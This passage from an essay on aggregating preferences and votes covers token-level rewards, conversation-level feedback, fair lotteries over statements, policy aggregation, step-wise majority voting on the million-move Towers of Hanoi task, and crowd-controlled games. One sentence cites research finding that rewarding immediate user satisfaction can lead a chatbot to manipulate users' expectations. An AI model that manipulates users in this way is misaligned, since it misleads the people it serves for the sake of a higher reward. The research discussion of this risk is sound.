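Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a naive version of their approach could favour tokens that are plausible locally but lead to a worse answer, and they designed the correction to reduce this risk. With Llama 3 8B, their two versions averaged 70.4 and 70.5 on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 66.2 for DPO and 67.9 for the best other method they tried. These results show that finer scores can make training more effective, but not that the scores represent a divided group of raters any better.

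In the earlier *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) train a reward for single tokens so that the combined scores of complete texts match a given ranking. Adding up positive scores would favour long texts, so they also try the average, a soft maximum and a soft minimum. The right choice depends on the task. If one key phrase makes a prompt effective, the maximum may reflect the prompt's quality better than the sum.

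Yang and colleagues reported in a January 2025 update that Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.3 on Arena-Hard, a test of chatbot answers, with token-level rewards and 36.6 with a single reward per answer. In follow-up work, however, they concluded that single tokens are too fine a unit and instead rewarded each segment of text that is complete in meaning. This fits Lang and Xia's advice to vote together on parts that depend on each other.

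When people label the steps, cost is the main obstacle. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that checks regulatory compliance in 12 reasoning steps, so judging the process takes 12 labels instead of the one needed to judge the final verdict. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) also considers a compromise in which experts label only every few steps. The model's reasoning is fully readable, but someone still has to check whether each step is valid.

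Labeling each step can be worth the extra work. A solution can contain two mistakes that cancel out and still reach the right answer. A model trained only on a label for that answer learns that the whole solution was good. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) notes that step labels often reveal errors that final answers hide. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues found in experiments that step labels improved results, though for some time there was no full theory of when they help.

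This evidence concerns reasoning, where a step is valid or invalid regardless of what the raters want, so it doesn't carry over to disagreements about values. Raters 1 and 2 could both say that L is a good first token while imagining different texts. Their agreement would be misleading, because each would prefer RL to the text the other has in mind.

### One reply or the whole conversation

The same choice arises for turns of a conversation. According to Lambert, developers normally collect preferences only on the reply to the final prompt. *MUSIC* (2025) finds that widely used preference datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs or longer conversations that differ only in the last turn. Raters therefore rarely compare whole conversations that develop differently.

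*MUSIC* trains reward models on additional pairs of conversations that differ in quality over several turns. These reward models agreed more closely with advanced language models that judged multi-turn conversations, and did no worse on single-turn tests. This is a reason to include whole conversations in the training data, although the judges were models rather than people.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected both kinds of judgment from people for *InterMT*. Thirty crowdworkers judged conversations containing text and images. They rated each turn on four criteria, such as whether it fitted the context, then rated the whole conversation on five more, such as whether it was complete and kept a consistent style. The dataset contains about 32,000 preference annotations.

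Chen and colleagues found that models trained to predict turn-level preferences captured people's views better than models trained directly on conversation-level preferences. But replies could score well one by one while the conversation drifted in style and left out key steps. Training on whole-conversation preferences also transferred more easily to single turns than the other way round. Chen and colleagues suggest that a person's overall preferences are more stable, while preferences about a turn depend on its context.

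These findings are compatible because a judgment can be easy to predict without being a good guide to behaviour. A reward model can learn to predict quite accurately which next reply raters will like, but an assistant that maximises the reward model's score can still produce a conversation they dislike.

*MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) shows in simulation that optimising each reply separately can make the whole conversation worse. One language model played a user and rated each reply, and another judged after five turns whether that user would be satisfied with the conversation. Some harmful replies were acceptable individually but did damage over five turns. The best results came from using the final judgments to choose, for each type of user, how to weight helpfulness against harmlessness in the replies. Because the users were simulated, the experiment can't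 show how often the problem occurs.

Even the end of a conversation may be too early to judge a chatbot's answers. A user can be happy with advice on what to buy but later be disappointed with the purchase. *RLHS* (2025) points out that rewarding immediate satisfaction can encourage a chatbot to manipulate what users expect. It proposes showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they give feedback. They then don't have to predict the outcome themselves, but the quality of their feedback depends on the quality of the simulation.

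Live votes would need models to stand in for people, which is harder when they have to look ahead. In Chen and colleagues' tests, AI annotators agreed with people on about 60% of judgments about single turns, and on markedly fewer about whole conversations. When five models from 2024 and 2025 picked the better of two options, they matched people's choices only 50–55% of the time for both turns and conversations, little better than guessing. Newer models may do better, but a developer would have to check this before letting them vote on anyone's behalf.

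### A fair lottery, one token at a time

Blair and Larson look ahead by starting from complete statements. They find the lottery over statements that maximizes the product of people's expected utilities (the Nash welfare), then pick tokens to match that lottery. A person's utility for a statement is the probability that her language model would write it.

Suppose each rater in the two-token example values only her favourite text. The best lottery gives LL, LR and RL a probability of 1/3 each. Two of these texts start with L, so the system picks L first with probability 2/3. After L, it picks either token with equal probability, and after R it always picks L. Each rater gets her favourite a third of the time. If each rater also values her second choice half as much as her favourite, the best lottery picks RL every time, since RL is everyone's first or second choice.

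The Nash lottery is fair in the sense that it lies in the core. The core is defined by letting any group of raters claim its proportional share of the probability, so one rater out of three can claim a third. A lottery is in the core if no group could use its share to make at least one of its members better off and none worse off. If the raters value only their favourites and always vote for them, the text always begins with L and Rater 3 gets nothing, so she could do better by claiming her third and putting it on RL. The Nash lottery already gives her that third.

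Blair and Larson prove that choosing tokens in this way preserves the fairness of the lottery. The probability of reaching any partial text equals the lottery's total probability for all the statements that begin with it. Both are 1 at the start, and they stay equal after every token because the system divides the current probability among the next tokens in the lottery's own proportions. Each complete statement therefore has exactly the probability that the lottery gave it, without anyone making a new collective decision along the way.

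The guarantee held on the tree of 81 possible statements. No group could improve on the Nash lottery, even as the simulated people's preferences were made more extreme. But it became very easy for some group to improve on always choosing the statement with the highest total utility, and steadily easier to improve on choosing statements uniformly at random.

Long statements make the full tree too large, so Blair and Larson suggest choosing blocks of several tokens at once. Grouping tokens loses nothing if every possible block remains available, but the method is meant to consider only some of them. The lottery is then in the core only relative to the remaining statements, and Blair and Larson prove that there is no limit to the factor by which this can reduce the product of people's utilities. For example, if two people both value one statement at 0.9 and another at 0.01, and only the second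 remains available, the product falls from 0.81 to 0.0001, a factor of 8,100. The theorem describes a worst case, and adding more statements never lowers the best achievable product.

A more basic limitation is that utility is based on the probability that a person's model would write a statement, which depends on the statement's length and wording as well as its content. Two statements that the person would find equally acceptable can therefore have very different utilities, and the core guarantees fairness only in terms of these utilities.

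### Hedging in search of a single statement

When people want one statement rather than a lottery, Blair and Larson look for the one that is best for the least satisfied person. They warn that a greedy search, which chooses each token without looking ahead, tends to produce hedged statements, because it picks a vague token when every informative one displeases someone.

A constructed example shows how much this can cost. A reply has two parts, and Ana's and Ben's scores for the parts add up.

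| Option for each part | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Address Ana's concern | 10 | 0 |
| Address Ben's concern | 0 | 10 |
| Say something vague | 3 | 3 |

A greedy search applies fairness at each step by choosing the option that leaves the less satisfied rater with the highest total so far. It chooses the vague option first, because either of the others would leave one rater on 0, and then chooses it again, so both raters end up with 6. Both would do better under a search that looked two steps ahead, which would address one concern and then the other, giving each rater 10.

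Blair and Larson tried two ways to avoid this. Finite lookahead considers sequences of up to four tokens, picks the best one, adds only its first token and repeats the process. Beam search keeps the four best partial statements. In both cases, the language model tidies up the final text.

They tested these methods on three questions from the Habermas Machine's dataset, such as "Are we living in a golden age of democracy?" Llama 3.1 8B stood in for each participant, prompted with that person's written opinion. The table shows the finished statement's perplexity for the stand-in that gave it the lowest probability. A perplexity of 4 means the stand-in gave each token a probability of 1/4 on average (geometric mean), so lower is better.

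| Method | Worst-off stand-in's perplexity |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Finite lookahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four complete statements | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine, run with prompts | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine statement | 15.69 |

Both search methods did better than choosing among complete statements, but this is weak evidence that people would prefer the results. The search optimises almost the same quantity that the table reports, and the same model wrote the statements, guided the search and scored the results. Best-of-four also chooses by perplexity, so comparing it with the search methods is reasonably fair. The original Habermas Machine statements came from a different model, which probably worsens their scores.

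The stand-ins also only roughly approximate people. Blair and Larson compared a model's scores with the ratings that 42 people had given to five statements about abortion. The scores predicted the ratings better when the prompt contained more of each person's opinion, but Blair and Larson describe the correlation as "still somewhat low" even with the full opinion.

Another experiment in the paper's appendix is more informative because it uses outside judges. Gemma 2 9B wrote statements on five questions. Gemma and Llama then scored them, and GPT-4.1 ranked six methods on behalf of each person. The last column gives the average rank from the least satisfied person, where 1 is best.

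| Method | Perplexity, Gemma | Perplexity, Llama | Worst rank, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 complete statements | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Best of 5 complete statements | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Finite lookahead | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |

By Gemma's own measure, both search methods beat the best of 5 and nearly match the best of 50, but by Llama's measure they do worse than the best of 5. GPT-4.1 ranks the best of 50 well ahead of either search. Widening the beam from four partial statements to eight made the results worse on all three measures. Blair and Larson think this may be because the search discards statements based on their incomplete scores.

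These results favour generating many complete statements and choosing among them, at least when a developer has enough compute for 50. The samples are small and the methods use different amounts of computation, so the results don't show that token-level search is useless. But much of its apparent advantage seems to come from fitting one model's probabilities. Blair and Larson recommend using the statements as material for further discussion rather than as binding decisions.

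### Choosing among whole policies

A developer could go further and let raters choose among policies, which are rules for what the assistant does in every situation. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) explain in *Policy Aggregation* why adding up everyone's rewards is an unreliable way to do this. Doubling all of one rater's rewards doesn't change how she ranks the policies, but it can change which policy has the highest total. Combining raters' rankings instead avoids this problem.

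The difficulty is the number of policies. In Alamdari and colleagues' test problem, an inspector monitors five warehouses, each of which can be normal, risky or in trouble, so there are 3^5 = 243 situations. The inspector can check one warehouse or none, which gives six actions in each situation and about 10^189 deterministic policies, too many to list, let alone rank.

Alamdari and colleagues therefore measure a policy's rank by volume. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it leads to each combination of situation and action. The points for all policies form a geometric shape, and a rater's rank for a policy is the share of the shape's volume made up of policies she likes no better. The researchers prove that, however many raters there are and however much they disagree, some policy does at least as well for every rater as about 37% (1/e) of all policies.

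Some voting rules are much easier to compute than others. A program that can estimate volumes can efficiently find the policy with the best guaranteed share for every rater. Finding the policy that the most raters rank first is NP-hard, even approximately. The complexity of the Borda count was still an open question, but Alamdari and colleagues give an approximate method that worked in their experiments.

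In the warehouse problem, the simulated raters had different priorities, and their rewards were deliberately put on different scales. With five raters who each cared about one warehouse, adding up the rewards produced a Gini index of 0.44, where 0 means that everyone does equally well. Maximising the reward of the worst-off rater gave 0.29, because this rule also depends on the scales. The Borda count and the rule based on guaranteed shares both gave about 0.02.

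Which policy is fairer also depends on whether fairness has to hold within each conversation or only on average. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) distinguishes between applying a fairness measure to each run separately and to each person's average over many runs. An assistant that flips a coin at the start of each conversation, then does everything Ana's way or everything Ben's way, is fair on average but never within a conversation. The per-run measure suits decisions that matter individually, while the average suits decisions that people repeat many times. In general, standard reinforcement learning can't find the best policy for either measure, so both need specialised algorithms.

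None of this scales easily to a language model. Every possible partial text is a separate situation, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^100 texts of twenty tokens. The guarantee would also mean little, because almost every policy for choosing tokens produces gibberish, and every rater would prefer any assistant that writes readable English to nearly all of them. A developer could instead ask raters to compare a short list of trained models, but someone would have to decide which models go on the list.

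## Voting at each step towards a shared goal

Ana, Ben and Chloe disagree about what the user should do about her colleague, and none of them is mistaken. Asking thousands more people like them wouldn't remove the cycle, because each majority would still be about two to one. Suppose the user has decided to report her colleague and asks how many days her company's policy gives her to do so. Two raters read the policy and answer 30, and the third answers 14. The vote is again two to one, but this question has a correct answer and all three raters want to give it. Somebody has misread the policy, so asking more raters would probably help.

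A developer can't tell from the votes alone which kind of disagreement this is. They also have to know whether something other than the raters' opinions settles the question, such as a written policy, a proof checker or the rules of a game. If something does, voting at every step can work extremely well, under conditions that are harder to meet than to state.

### The jury theorem

Condorcet, who described majority cycles, also gave the classic argument for trusting majorities. His jury theorem concerns a group that votes between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that voters make their mistakes independently and all have the same chance of being right, which is above 50%. The chance that the majority is right then increases with the size of the group (for odd numbers of voters) and approaches 100%.

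| Number of voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 60% of the time | If each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

As the last column shows, voting amplifies errors when voters are more often wrong than right. With three or more options, a large group will still succeed even if its voters are right less than half of the time, provided that each voter is more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one.

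### How errors compound

Accuracy matters more in a long task, because one mistake can ruin everything that follows. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time (0.99^100). It completes 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

Suppose three voters with this accuracy make their mistakes independently. If they vote at every step, the majority is right 99.97% of the time, and the group completes 100 steps 97% of the time. If each voter instead completes the whole task alone and they vote on the results, at least two of the three results are right only 30% of the time. Voting at each step works better here because it removes a mistake before anyone builds on it, whereas in the examples about values, judging complete outcomes was usually safer.

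### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied this idea to a very long task, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as more disks were added.

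The new system asks a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for one move at a time. The prompt contains a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The system keeps sampling answers until one is k votes ahead of every other, then passes the position from that answer to the next step.

The chance of success follows from a symmetry. Suppose each vote is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, which is the worst case. Any sequence of votes that puts the right answer k votes ahead has a mirror image that puts the wrong answer k votes ahead. The sequence in which the right answer wins is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image, because it contains k more right votes than wrong ones. The right answer therefore wins a step with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k), and the chance of getting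 all s steps right is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

The table applies this formula to the 20-disk puzzle.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of no mistakes with a 1% error rate | With a 0.1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 2 | Almost zero | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | Almost 100% |

The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. In the legend behind the puzzle, there are 64 disks, which take about 18 quintillion moves, but with a 0.1% error rate a lead of seven votes would be enough for a 95% chance of success.

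Meyerson and colleagues estimated that they needed a lead of three votes, and the system then made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The first three votes settled the great majority of steps, though one step took 18 rounds.

The task suited this method unusually well, for reasons that don't apply to writing the first sentence of a piece of advice. The strategy specified a single correct move in every position, so the voters didn't have to plan and correct votes always matched. Each step was so small that the model rarely got it wrong. Voters also didn't have to anticipate later votes, because a move that followed the strategy was right whatever the next voters thought.

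Small steps also kept the cost down. If each voter had to write out 1,000 moves before the votes were compared, correct votes would be very rare. With a 1% error rate, the formula for expected cost implies that the whole task would be more than 10,000 times as expensive. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish between carrying out a plan and having the insight to devise one, and their main experiment tested only the first. They report that a version that also votes on how to divide up the task showed promising early results in multiplying large numbers.

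The voters were repeated samples from one model, not people, so voting removes random errors but doesn't combine different points of view. If the same system voted on whether the user should confront her colleague, a large lead for one answer would show only what GPT-4.1 mini usually recommends.

### When voters share a mistake

The formula also assumes that the samples make their mistakes independently, which was only roughly true even for this puzzle. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. This happened far more often when the system accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Meyerson and colleagues therefore discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Length was a useful sign of error, since answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time,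 compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

A constructed example shows how much shared mistakes can matter. Suppose 90% of questions are easy, and each voter gets them right 95% of the time. The other 10% contain a trap, and each voter gets them right only 30% of the time. A single voter is right 88.5% of the time overall. A vote among three raises this to 91.5%, but as more voters are added the figure falls back towards 90%, because a large group gets almost every easy question right and almost every trap wrong. A task of 20 steps with the same mixture has only a 12% chance of containing no trap. If one mistake ruins the task, even a huge group voting at every step will fail about 88% of the time.

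Voting among agents that work in several steps seems to have this problem. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave 200 questions to four agents, each built on a different model. The agents had to search for articles, read them and combine facts from more than one. Each agent attempted each question ten times, for a total of 8,000 runs.

| Model | One run | Majority of three | Majority of ten |
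|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 71.7% |

A vote among three runs added 0 to 2 percentage points. Mehta contrasts this with gains of 5 to 17 points in earlier work, where models reasoned through a single question without tools, and attributes the difference to agents making systematic mistakes. A wrong early action commits the agent to a wrong path, and if most runs make the same mistake, they agree on a wrong answer. On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, the runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, yet the majority answer was wrong.

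The comparison with single questions is rough, because the earlier gains came from older models on different tasks. These agents also voted only on their final answers, so the experiment didn't test voting at each step. A vote on the first search could correct runs that went wrong by chance, but it wouldn't help where most runs make the same bad search, since that search would win.

Agreement was more useful for deciding when to answer. When the system answered only if three runs agreed, three of the four models got 87–88% of their answers right, but they answered only 54–62% of the questions. Requiring agreement raised Gemini's accuracy by only about one point.

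*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that different agents may also repeat the same faulty reasoning, because language models often have similar training data and biases. The paper's system finds the points where the agents' reasoning diverges and asks another model to compare the next few steps of each branch, instead of counting answers. This was on average about 3 points more accurate than majority voting across four ways of organising the agents and four sets of test questions.

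The difference was largest when the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right. Majority voting always fails in these cases by definition, while the new system found the right answer in 65% of them on school mathematics problems and 82% on competition problems. Part of the gain may come from the judging model's extra training, which used questions with known answers. A judging model without the tree or the training did no better than a majority vote overall. The method also depends on there being a mistake to find, and comparing Ana's reasons with Ben's may not reveal one.

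### Choosing tokens or choosing answers

If correcting mistakes early is so valuable, the ideal step might be a single token. Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models*, give a mathematical argument for this. Suppose a model writes the right next token with probability p, given that everything before it is right. It proposes N candidates, and a selector picks the right one with probability q_s if it is among them. The chance of getting that token right is then

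q = q_s × (1 − (1 − p)^N).

If q is greater than p by at least some fixed percentage at every token, the advantage multiplies with each token. Choosing among N complete answers can make a correct result at most N times as likely. For long enough texts, choosing token by token is therefore more likely to produce a correct result.

For a text of 100 tokens with p = 0.95 and eight candidates, a single attempt is entirely right 0.6% of the time. Even a perfect selector among eight complete answers succeeds only 4.6% of the time, because usually none of them is right. A token selector that is right on each token 99% of the time gets the whole text right 37% of the time. At 94% accuracy per token, its success rate falls to 0.2%, which is worse than not selecting.

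The argument therefore holds only if, before seeing the rest of the text, the selector can recognise the right token more reliably than the model writes it. There must also be only one correct token at each position. This is a reasonable assumption when copying a number from a chart, but not when giving advice, which can begin well in many ways.

Kaya and colleagues tested the idea with a small model that answers questions about images. They gave it eight slightly altered versions of each image and question. At each step, they averaged the eight sets of next-token probabilities and chose the most likely token. This raised the average score over nine benchmarks from 43.8 to 47.9. Taking a vote among the top tokens from the eight versions raised it less, to 46.6, probably because a vote discards how confident the model was in each token.

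Majority voting on complete answers averaged 40.9 across the nine benchmarks, but nearly all of its shortfall against the token method comes from one multiple-choice benchmark, where it scored 3.6. On the other eight, it averaged 45.5, slightly above the token method's 45.2. On image captioning, the most open-ended task, having the model combine eight complete captions into one scored 29.5, compared with 15.9 for the token method. The experiments support averaging over altered inputs, but they don't show that combining predictions at each token is generally better than combining complete answers.

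### Three crowds at the controls

People have also tried to steer a single player or machine by combining their choices at each step. In 1999, more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries played together in a chess game against Garry Kasparov, then widely considered the world's best player. The team played the move with the most votes, even if it had no majority. Each pair of moves took about two days, which gave voters time to debate the recommendations of four young players on an online forum.

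One of the four advisers, 15-year-old Irina Krush, maintained a tree of the variations that forum members had found and refuted. The voters chose her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. On move 18, the other three advisers all recommended a different move, but hers won by 43% to 35%. Following her advice gave the crowd a continuous plan, and after 50 moves the position was still a theoretical draw. Kasparov eventually won in 62 moves and said that he had never put as much effort into any other game. Three years earlier, Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten an online crowd. Two games against different opponents are only weak evidence that discussion made the crowd stronger.

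It also made the crowd dependent on the same analysis. The decisive mistake came on move 54, when voters followed Krush and others on the forum. Later computer analysis showed that the moves the remaining three advisers had recommended would have kept the draw.

The jury theorem's arithmetic shows that a little copying can make a large crowd likely to repeat a leader's mistakes. Suppose that independent voters choose the right one of two moves 60% of the time, and the other voters copy a leader. When the leader is wrong, a large crowd will probably choose correctly only if fewer than one in six voters copy.

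*Twitch Plays Pokémon* was far less organised. In February 2014, an anonymous programmer let viewers of a live video stream control the game *Pokémon Red* by typing commands in a chat room. At first the game carried out every command in order, a mode later called anarchy. Within a week, after players got stuck in a maze, the programmer added a democracy mode, which counted commands over a short period and carried out the most popular one. Players could also vote on which mode to use. About 1.16 million people took part, up to 121,000 at once, and they finished the game after more than 16 days of continuous play, while one person usually needs a few dozen hours.

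Anarchy is particularly bad at tasks in which one wrong step undoes many right ones. If 5% of commands push the character off a ledge, the chance of getting through 50 commands without falling is 8%. A vote would almost always filter out those few wrong commands. Yet some players disliked democracy so much that they protested by repeatedly voting to open the game's menu, which stopped all progress.

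The clearest evidence comes from Legion, a system that lets several online workers control one computer program together. *Real-time Crowd Control of Existing Interfaces* (Lasecki, Murray and colleagues, 2011) tested it with paid workers who could not communicate with each other. In one task, workers drove a small robot around obstacles to a tea kettle, with about three of them active at any moment. In another, they copied a table from a photograph into a spreadsheet. The researchers tested each rule for combining the workers' inputs ten times per task, with a ten-minute limit on each run.

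| Rule | Robot runs completed | Average time | Spreadsheets completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker throughout | 4 of 10 | 56 seconds | Not tested |
| Carry out every command | 8 of 10 | 206 seconds | Not tested |
| Weighted vote every second | 8 of 10 | 232 seconds | 0 of 10 |
| Random worker, replaced when inactive | 10 of 10 | 166 seconds | 9 of 10 |
| Elected leader | 10 of 10 | 102 seconds | 9 of 10 |

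Under the last rule, the system compared each worker's recent commands with the whole crowd's. Every second, it gave control to the worker who had agreed with the crowd most, with recent agreement counting more. That worker's commands took effect immediately. A worker could stay in control for many steps, but would lose it after diverging from the crowd.

### Conflicting aims, delay or no common plan

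Lasecki and colleagues attribute Legion's trouble with voting mainly to the lack of a shared plan. Conflicting aims can't explain much of it, because the workers all had the same task and earned a bonus for agreeing with one another. If half the workers want to go left around an obstacle and half want to go right, small changes in who votes can turn the robot left, then right, and drive it into the obstacle. Each winning command has the most support at that moment, but the resulting path matches nobody's plan. The spreadsheet allowed many more ways to disagree, because workers could fill in the cells in any order.

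Delay made this worse. Even when workers only had to type a letter that appeared on the screen, their response took 0.85 seconds on average to register, so two workers with the same intention could easily vote in different one-second periods. Pokémon players had a longer delay and often reacted to a situation that had already changed. They also had conflicting aims, since some enjoyed the chaos or wanted to disrupt the game. The chess players had plenty of time and mostly wanted the same result, which leaves a shared error of judgment as the explanation for their decisive mistake.

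A temporary leader solved most of Legion's problem without any discussion. Ten runs are too few to tell eight successes from ten, but the difference between zero and nine completed spreadsheets is much too large to be chance. A randomly chosen leader completed as many tasks as an elected one, so the main benefit came from letting one person's plan continue for several steps. Electing the leader made the robot significantly faster, but the time saved on spreadsheets could have been chance. A single worker with no replacement did badly mainly because workers tended to leave if they didn't finish quickly.

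Seeing the others' choices didn't help by itself. In early tests, Lasecki and colleagues showed workers which command the crowd had chosen, and workers began copying it to raise their agreement scores. The chess forum worked better because people shared reasons and refutations as well as vote counts.

A group of models writing a text could use Legion's method by letting one write a whole paragraph before the others decide whether to replace it. If the models share a goal, each plan then lasts long enough to work. With Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's preferences, each paragraph would be consistent, but whichever model writes the first one may decide what the user should do.
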